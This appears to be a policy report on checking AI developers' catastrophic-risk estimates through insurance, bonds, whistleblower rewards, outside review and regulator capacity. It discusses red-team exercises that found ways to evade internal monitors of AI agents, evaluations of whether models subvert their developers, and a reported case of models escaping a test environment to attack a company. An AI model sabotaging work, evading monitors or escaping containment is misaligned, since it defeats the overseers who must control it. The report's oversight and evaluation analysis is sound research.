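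Peer prediction rewards answers according to how they compare with other people's. In one version, the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Answers that prove more common than predicted score higher. Suppose 40% of experts say that a risk is above 0.1% a year, but the average prediction was that 25% would. Those experts score ln(40/25), or about +0.47, and those who gave the other answer score ln(60/75), or about −0.22. Honest answers can score better under this rule because people tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect others to underestimate how common it is.

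*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using this method to price a compulsory government insurance scheme. The government would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts that includes the developers. Since a developer would have a reason to give a low estimate, Trout suggests either making the survey rewards very large or leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. He would also ensure that most respondents were independent experts.

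Collusion is a serious weakness, because respondents who agree on an answer in advance can all score well without telling the truth. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, modest rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on participants surveying experts just before the official survey. But a few large companies might not need a secret agreement to coordinate. If a trade association published a paper that put the risk at 0.01%, every company would know which answer to expect from the others. The questions would also concern models of a given size in general, so the answers might not show that one developer's model was unusually dangerous.

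### Insurance and liability

An insurer that must pay for a catastrophe has a financial reason to estimate the risk well, and a regulator can use its premium to check the developer's estimate. If an insurer charges $8 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and its premiums are usually twice its expected losses, it expects to lose about $4 million a year. That implies a 0.4% chance each year of paying out in full. If the developer reported 0.2%, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference.

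The two figures have to cover the same event. A liability insurer pays only when the developer is legally responsible. If courts would hold the developer responsible for half of such disasters, a 0.4% chance that the insurer pays implies a 0.8% chance of a disaster. The developer also needs a reason to be honest with its insurer. The law could make the filing part of the insurance application and let the insurer, after paying victims, recover the money from a developer that had knowingly understated the risk. Cancelling the cover instead would also hurt the victims, who would lose the insurer's payment.

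*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have a mixed record. They have audited their clients and paid for safety research, but some have charged too little in order to win business or helped clients hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. It would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together, and would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive's premium would do little more than repeat the developer's own estimate, whereas the other members of a mutual would have to pay if one of them understated its risk.

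Private insurance covers only the smaller catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are almost impossible to insure. If each death is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion policy covers 1,000 deaths. In the earlier example of a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer would expect to pay only $1 million of it, so the premium would reflect a thousandth of the risk.

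In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. His example is a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. That comes to about 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. If the system also had a 50% chance of causing an accident that victims could sue over, the punitive damages would have to be $162 billion to make the developer bear the full expected harm.

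A jury would have to estimate the risk the developer should have seen when it released the system, and could compare that estimate with the one the developer filed. Weil thinks juries could be quite inaccurate and still create the right incentive, as long as their errors were not mostly in one direction. But a jury would make its estimate only after an accident. US law also restricts punitive damages to malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For an attack that did $600 million of harm, punitive damages at nine times that amount would be $5.4 billion, a fifteenth of the $81 billion. Trout's 2024 paper adds that useful warning accidents might be rare, and that companies might find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

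Another way to cover larger losses is to make developers pay for each other's disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes such a scheme. If one company caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the other developers would cover the remaining $200 billion. Their shares would depend on how risky each one was, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. Rivals understand the technology better than most insurers, so the prices they agreed on for insuring one another would be informative about risk.

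The regulator could use the filed estimates to set each developer's share. Each developer would then want to file a low number, but its rivals would have a reason to challenge it, because a lower share for one company means higher shares for the others. To do so, they would need to see enough of its evidence, and sharing that might expose trade secrets or break competition law. Friedman suggests a legal exemption for safety agreements, and concedes that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely found the first company liable. Even the whole industry together could not pay for the worst cases. For comparison, Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

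### Bonds and prediction markets

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money, and the developer pays them a high yield. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Because this kind of risk is new, investors would want an additional four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay a total of 10–14% a year.

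A regulator could work backwards from a bond's yield to its expected loss. Multiples on past bonds have been roughly 2 to 5, so a yield of 12% would imply an expected loss of between 2% and 4% a year. That range is narrow compared with the invented filing's, but it depends on the multiple staying within its past range. For a risk of 0.2%, investors' dislike of an unfamiliar product could easily affect the price more than the risk itself.

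AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million each could initially support bonds worth $350–500 million. At $10 million a life, $500 million covers 50 deaths, which is about where California's definition of catastrophe begins. The article suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they distrusted the definition of the disaster, or because a disaster would hurt their technology shares at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)* explains that AI catastrophe bonds have not formed because there is no accepted trigger for payouts. An outage at an AI company, for example, is easy to observe but may have little to do with the losses people want to insure.

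In a prediction market, traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if a developer's model contributes to a catastrophe within a year. A price of 0.4 cents would suggest a probability of 0.4%, but prices this small are unreliable. Someone who thought a catastrophe impossible could buy the opposite contract. If safe investments earned 4% interest, though, they would pay no more than about 96 cents for $1 in a year. The price of the catastrophe contract could therefore stay near 4 cents even if nobody thought a catastrophe likely, unless the market paid interest on deposits. A developer could also push the price down cheaply in a market with little trading. A bet on extinction would be worthless even if it were correct. Markets on safeguard failures or serious cyber incidents would have fewer of these problems, because the probabilities are larger and traders would soon learn who was right.

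### The banking multiplier

The banking penalties described in the previous section apply without any need to prove that the bank lied. Supervisors multiply the bank's own risk estimate to set its capital requirement, and the multiplier rises with the number of days in the past 250 on which losses exceeded the reported level. A table in BIS rules, from the Bank for International Settlements, sets these values:

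| Days above the reported level | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

If losses are meant to exceed the reported level on 1 day in 100, as is usual, an accurate model will produce an average of 2.5 such days in 250. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's rulebook, explains that the zone boundaries balance the risk of penalising accurate models against the risk of missing inaccurate ones. An accurate model has about an 11% probability of reaching five such days by chance. A model whose losses exceed the reported level three times as often as they should has about a 13% probability of staying below five.

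The multiplier is too small to deter underreporting by itself. If a bank halves its reported risk and receives the maximum multiplier of 2.00, it needs capital equal to 1.0 times its true risk. That is a third less than the 1.5 times it would need if it reported honestly, and the bank keeps this advantage unless the supervisor stops it from using its own model. This helps to explain why Sizova found that the penalties did not deter misreporting. For AI, where an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, a useful multiplier would have to rise above ten.

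An AI version would also need events to count, so each month a developer could file an upper limit for each of 20 indicators, such as the share of outside testers' attacks that got past its filters, the hours a safeguard was not running, and the number of times a model left its test environment. If the developer expected to exceed each limit 5% of the time, it should exceed about 12 of the 240 limits it filed each year. An honest developer would have only about a 1% chance of exceeding more than 20, if the indicators were independent. If a developer did exceed more than 20, the regulator could scale up its filed risk of catastrophe before comparing it with any legal limit on that risk.

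Developers might set the limits so high that they never exceed them. A bank that does this has to hold more capital. An AI developer would face a similar deterrent if its risk model had to use the same limits as inputs, because exaggerating the filter's failure rate would raise its estimate of catastrophic risk. The indicators would also not be fully independent, since one software fault could affect several at once.

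### Personal certification and whistleblower rewards

Investigators can prove that a company concealed a higher estimate, even though nobody can prove that the 0.2% it filed was false. The law could therefore require executives to certify that the filing gives the company's best estimate and discloses any higher figure its analysts produced. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its accounts, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying false ones. A personal penalty also matters to executives whose company could easily afford a fine. However, prosecutors must prove what the executive knew, and managers as poorly informed as NASA's were could sign in good faith. The lead analysts should therefore probably have to certify the figure too.

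Rewards would make people more likely to reveal a hidden estimate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid AI researcher to risk their career. A $300 million penalty would yield $30–90 million.

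In the previous section's examples, a developer gained from understating its risk estimate if the chance of exposure was below 10%. That chance was about 6% when only three employees knew the real estimate and each had a 2% chance of reporting the understatement. If a reward raised each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance of exposure would be about 27%, and the developer would no longer gain from understating.

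*Extinction Bounties*, a campaign website, proposes giving the entire fine to whoever first exposes a violation, and describes the suspicion this would create among colleagues as a benefit. In an honest company, that suspicion could discourage engineers from discussing worrying results. Paying rewards only for exposing deliberate concealment, and not for honest disagreement about a number, would carry less of this risk. But it would not deter a company from discouraging its analysts from ever producing a higher figure. To address this, the certification could also cover how estimates are made, for example by requiring analysts to record theirs before anyone told them what figure would allow the release.

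## Who could re-estimate the figures, and how would adversarial review work?

Incentives for honest reporting work better if someone outside the company can tell when a figure is too low. Outsiders can do four jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A reviewer of the reasoning assesses whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. An adversarial reviewer looks for ways the estimate could be wrong or too low. An independent estimator builds a separate risk model and produces a new figure.

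These people could reach different verdicts on the same filing. Suppose a developer files an estimate of 0.2% a year but leaves out the risk that an employee steals the AI model, which adds 0.3%. The auditor would pass the filing if the framework didn't mention theft, and the reviewer of the reasoning might find every listed step sound. The adversarial reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the omission, but might be able to say only that 0.2% was too low. An independent estimator who thought of theft would report 0.5%.

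| Task | Current practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | AI companies promised outside auditors in a White House accord in September 2026 | Yearly, for large developers |
| Checking the reasoning | Reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports | Assessments at least every six months, for very large developers |
| Attacking the estimate | Attacks on single safeguards | No explicit duty |
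| Making a fresh estimate | METR's study of the speed of AI progress | No explicit duty, but the government could order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings |

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most of the published reviews come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of that report with and without redactions. METR agreed with the company's assessment after examining Anthropic's argument, which is easier than building a separate one.

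METR also saw an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR reviewed a February version and a March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

The sharpest published disagreement is over Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) objected that the claim relied on a staff survey with too few people and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of ten people with one "yes", eight "no" and one missing answer, this would lower the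 result from 11% to 10%, but the true share would be 20% if the missing answer was a "yes".

METR said it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So a company can support a defensible rating with a poor argument, and a reviewer who checks only the rating would miss this. That matters because the company may use the same argument again for a more capable model.

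None of these three reviews led Anthropic to change a rating. The company did raise its misalignment rating, but it did so in its August report, before METR published its reviews of that report in October and November. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of an earlier report and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models, which supplies inputs to an estimate but doesn't check the whole estimate. Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee further reviews; according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public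 reviews.

Anthropic also gave one of its own AI models, Mythos 5, internal documents and asked it to judge how candid the August report was. The model judged the report mostly candid, but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported and noted that the most informative incident was missing. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. An AI reviewer is cheap and can read far more than a person, but Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed, so its review wasn't independent.

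Adversarial work has concentrated on safeguards. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff attacked the systems each company uses to monitor AI agents internally. An employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, joined the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Such findings can greatly change a risk estimate. If a developer assumes that its monitors catch 99% of sabotage attempts, but attackers find a method that evades them 10% of the time, an attempt using that method is ten times as likely to go unnoticed as the developer assumed.

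### A second estimate of how fast AI is improving

METR came closest to re-estimating a company's figure when it studied how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic reported in its Haiku 5.5 system card that progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

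The interval contains 1.7, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But the difference could affect a decision, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if AI progress doubles in speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. A company that left its newest models out of the calculation would be slower to notice that it had crossed the threshold.

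METR worked on the study from mid-August to late October. It saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

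The study shows that an outside team with deep access can re-estimate an important input in about 11 weeks. It was not blind, since METR worked closely with two Anthropic employees who were experts on the question, and it measured progress, not harm. Readers can't check the result because Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

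### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

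On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as exceptions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

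OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the partners credible but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs, so evaluators have narrower access than employees.

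Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose OpenAI filed a risk estimate of 0.1% and an engineer told Apollo that her team had estimated 1%. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no document showing it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report the 1%. Neither company's announced terms call for evaluators to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

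### Licensed verification organisations

Under the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, licensed outside bodies called independent verification organisations would assess very large developers. The bill would give them timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and they would have to describe any significant limits on that access in their reports.

The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer could not soften it first. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have seven days to say so. The developer would have to publish the report but could redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material if it explained why. The Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad.

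The bill does not explicitly ask for a second estimate, so these organisations could apply its balancing test by checking the developer's reasoning. But the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". If the original assessor had estimated a probability, the Under Secretary could ask another organisation to re-estimate it.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would lose the licence if its independence were compromised, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This would reward assessors for finding faults, but letting developers choose their assessors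 would encourage leniency. If a harsh report carried a 10% chance of losing a client, and officials discovered lenient reports only after a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.2%, leniency would usually be safer for the assessor. Regular repeat assessments by a different organisation would correct much of this imbalance.

Other penalties for a careless assessor would be weak. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for wilful misconduct, and only over deaths or serious injuries. Under the bill's separate compliance audit, the developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results. The bill leaves detailed rules on verification organisations' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

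Anthropic's draft bill would also require developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Unless the final text ruled it out, developers could pay these evaluators directly, as Anthropic already pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. To dispute Anthropic's estimates, Faculty would have to disagree publicly with a client that also has a joint business group with Accenture. An official applying the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would have a reason to question that arrangement.

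### The review of the Reactor Safety Study

The best precedent for outside review of a catastrophic risk estimate comes from nuclear power. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which inspired Jackson and colleagues, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimated that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about 5. After scientists and members of Congress criticized the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

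In 1978 the Lewis committee reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed gaps in the data and weaknesses in the statistical methods, and complained that the calculations were very hard to follow. It also criticised the executive summary, which many people had read as proof that reactors were safe. But it praised the general method and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979 the commission accepted the findings and withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

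The committee reached a useful conclusion without making a new estimate, and reviewers of the invented filing could do the same. Suppose they agreed with its median of 0.2% but thought the true figure could differ from it by a factor of 30 instead of 10. The range would become roughly 0.007% to 6%, and the mean would rise from about 0.53% to about 1.7%. A developer that had to keep its mean below 1% would no longer comply, even though its median had not changed.

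Harold Lewis's group had an advantage over most of METR's readers because the Reactor Safety Study included thousands of published pages of scenarios and calculations. A reviewer can't challenge the inputs of an AI risk estimate if the developer has given only a word such as "low".

### Does debate narrow disagreement?

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project tested this most directly for AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A group of worried experts debated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 with a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other, and their estimates finished about 20 percentage points apart.

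One of the best questions found for testing the two groups' views by 2030 was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups agreed much more about the risk of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon harm would come and what form it would take.

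The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and asked them about a distant event. Reviewers of a filing would discuss next year's risk from a model they could test, so they would have more chances to settle a point with evidence. But a regulator should not count on discussion to produce a single figure. If it demanded one, the less stubborn side might give in. Debate is more useful for finding which assumptions cause the disagreement.

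### A procedure for re-estimating a filing

A regulator could design a review for that purpose. First, it would fix the event, period, baseline and other entries on the standard form. The developer would then file its estimate under seal, and an outside panel would make its own without seeing the developer's. People who have seen an estimate tend to keep their own close to it, so at this stage the panel would receive only test results, usage and incident records, and a description of the safeguards. It could ask for more information and would list anything the developer refused to provide.

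Once both estimates were final, the two sides would exchange their risk models and compare the inputs. For example, the developer might have estimated 0.2% a year for one kind of attack and the panel 1.2%.

| Input | Developer | Panel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds if safeguards don't stop it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 39% |
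| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 51% |
| Yearly risk | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6 | 100% |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the ratios between the two sides' inputs multiply to give the sixfold gap (1.2 × 2 × 2.5 = 6). Each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 6. The disagreement about safeguards accounts for about half the gap, and the number of attempts for only a tenth. The reviewers would do best to start with the safeguards, which are also the easiest input to test. Scenarios that only one side included have no ratio, so they would go on a separate list.

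A team of attackers would then test the disputed input. If 180 of 400 staged attempts got past the safeguards, both sides might adopt 45% for that input. The developer's estimate would rise to 0.45% and the panel's would fall to about 1.1%, shrinking the gap from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. The attackers would also examine assumptions the two sides shared, because both could be making the same mistake.

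Finally, each side would revise its estimate separately. The regulator would publish both figures, the reasons for the remaining gap and any dissent within the panel. Publishing dissent is useful because a panel's average can hide the views of a well-informed minority. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some internal disagreements over its study of Anthropic, and a reader would want to know how far apart the members' estimates were.

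### Conflicts of interest, scarce reviewers and secrecy

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, but its research requires the model access and free usage that AI companies give it. A company that disliked a review could invite a different evaluator next time. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That rule would exclude some obvious conflicts of interest, but developers could still choose their reviewers. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a fee and assigning reviewers itself.

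There may be too few reviewers. If five developers each filed twice a year, and each review took six people four months, as Apollo's work at OpenAI will, the ten reviews would require at least four teams. That is only 24 people, but they would have to understand AI training, risk modelling and either weapons or cybersecurity. Evaluators embedded at a company couldn't make a blind estimate if they had already discussed the company's own figure. AI companies have also discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

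The regulator could reduce the workload by choosing two of the ten filings at random each year for a full re-estimate. Developers would have to prepare every filing as if it might be chosen. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organisations could also hire specialists for part of an assessment, and the specialists would have to follow the same independence and confidentiality rules. The Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there were enough verification organisations and whether they were really independent.

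Relying on the same few reviewers is also risky because an organisation whose staff share a mistaken view of AI risk could repeat the mistake at every company it reviews. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic separate even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. This limits leaks, but staff on separate teams could still make the same mistake.

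Reviewers also become targets for anyone who wants the developers' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. So developers have good reason to limit copying and to require some work on their own premises. But secrecy can also keep risk evidence from reviewers. According to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. A law could protect anyone who gives risk information to a licensed reviewer. It could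 also let the developer redact technical details from the public version, but not the two estimates.

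## Could a regulator challenge a developer's figure?

To reject an estimate of 0.2% a year as too low, a regulator needs access to the model and the developer's test data, staff who can build a rival estimate, the legal power to demand what the filing leaves out, and reasons that a court will accept. The developer already has the model, the data and the staff. Touzet and colleagues list this kind of information asymmetry, such as outside researchers' lack of access to a model's trained parameters, among the causes of uncertainty about AI risk.

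### Staff, budgets and powers

| Body | Resources | Power over a developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 40 people in its AI safety unit (2026) | Can demand evidence, test models, order changes and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 people, around 90 of them technical (August 2025) | None: it has no law to enforce |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11.0 million (2026 financial year) | None |
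| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 creates no technical unit there | Receives summaries, but cannot test models or impose penalties |

In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety code called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the AI Act (statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). A year later, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Stan counted 36 people in the unit (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

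The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two in 2027. Filling them all would bring the total to about 111, little more than half of the 200 the chairs wanted, although the chairs may have meant a slightly different team.

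Pay is one obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment takes months, and only EU citizens can apply. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until 2026. The UK institute pays more than usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The Code's chairs noted that the institute had sent recruiters to California.

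A full re-estimate might take six people four months, judging by Apollo's assignment at OpenAI. Forty people who did nothing else could complete about 20 re-estimates a year. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have the heaviest duties, and if each updated one report every six months, the office would receive 10 to 30 reports a year. It could re-estimate a sample of them, but probably not all, since the unit has other work.

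The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 staff in the mid-2020s and oversaw 94 operating reactors. That is about 30 people per reactor, though some staff worked on other matters, such as nuclear waste. The NRC also keeps its own risk model of each plant, so its analysts can compare an operator's result with theirs. No AI regulator has anything similar.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) is the source of the $11.0 million figure and also lists a request for $28.0 million in 2027. The think tank IFP puts the centre's current operating budget at $15 million. At $1 million per researcher, $11.0 million would pay for at most 11 researchers and $15 million for at most 15. Representative Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according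 to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The five focus areas that NIST (2026) lists for the centre include tracking competition with China and supporting the secure deployment of American AI, but not enforcement. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If it stopped publishing them, other agencies might still use them, but the public could not compare them with a developer's claims.

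California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't let the office demand the calculations behind a developer's summary, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

### Access to the evidence

The AI Office can itself evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient or if its scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can then request the source code and appoint experts from the panel.

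The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. The office could use such a request to obtain the calculations behind a rating of "moderate", because companies risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers.

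Getting access to the model can be harder. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). During such a delay, the AI Office would have to rely on documents the developer wrote.

Risk estimates for unreleased models may be the hardest to challenge, because a regulator's power over models still in testing is open to dispute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. The New York Times found that the attack's legal status was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission maintains that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal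 market, but a company could dispute that in court.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration had decades of experience and clear legal authority, but it accepted a badly mistaken safety assessment from Boeing for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

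Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, not a "catastrophic" one. That classification mattered more than any calculation that followed it. FAA guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight-hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time.

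Boeing's classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. A House committee reported in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA.

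During development, Boeing also increased the movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

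After the first crash, the FAA made its own estimate that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. A rival estimate therefore doesn't help much unless the regulator has decided in advance what result would lead it to act.

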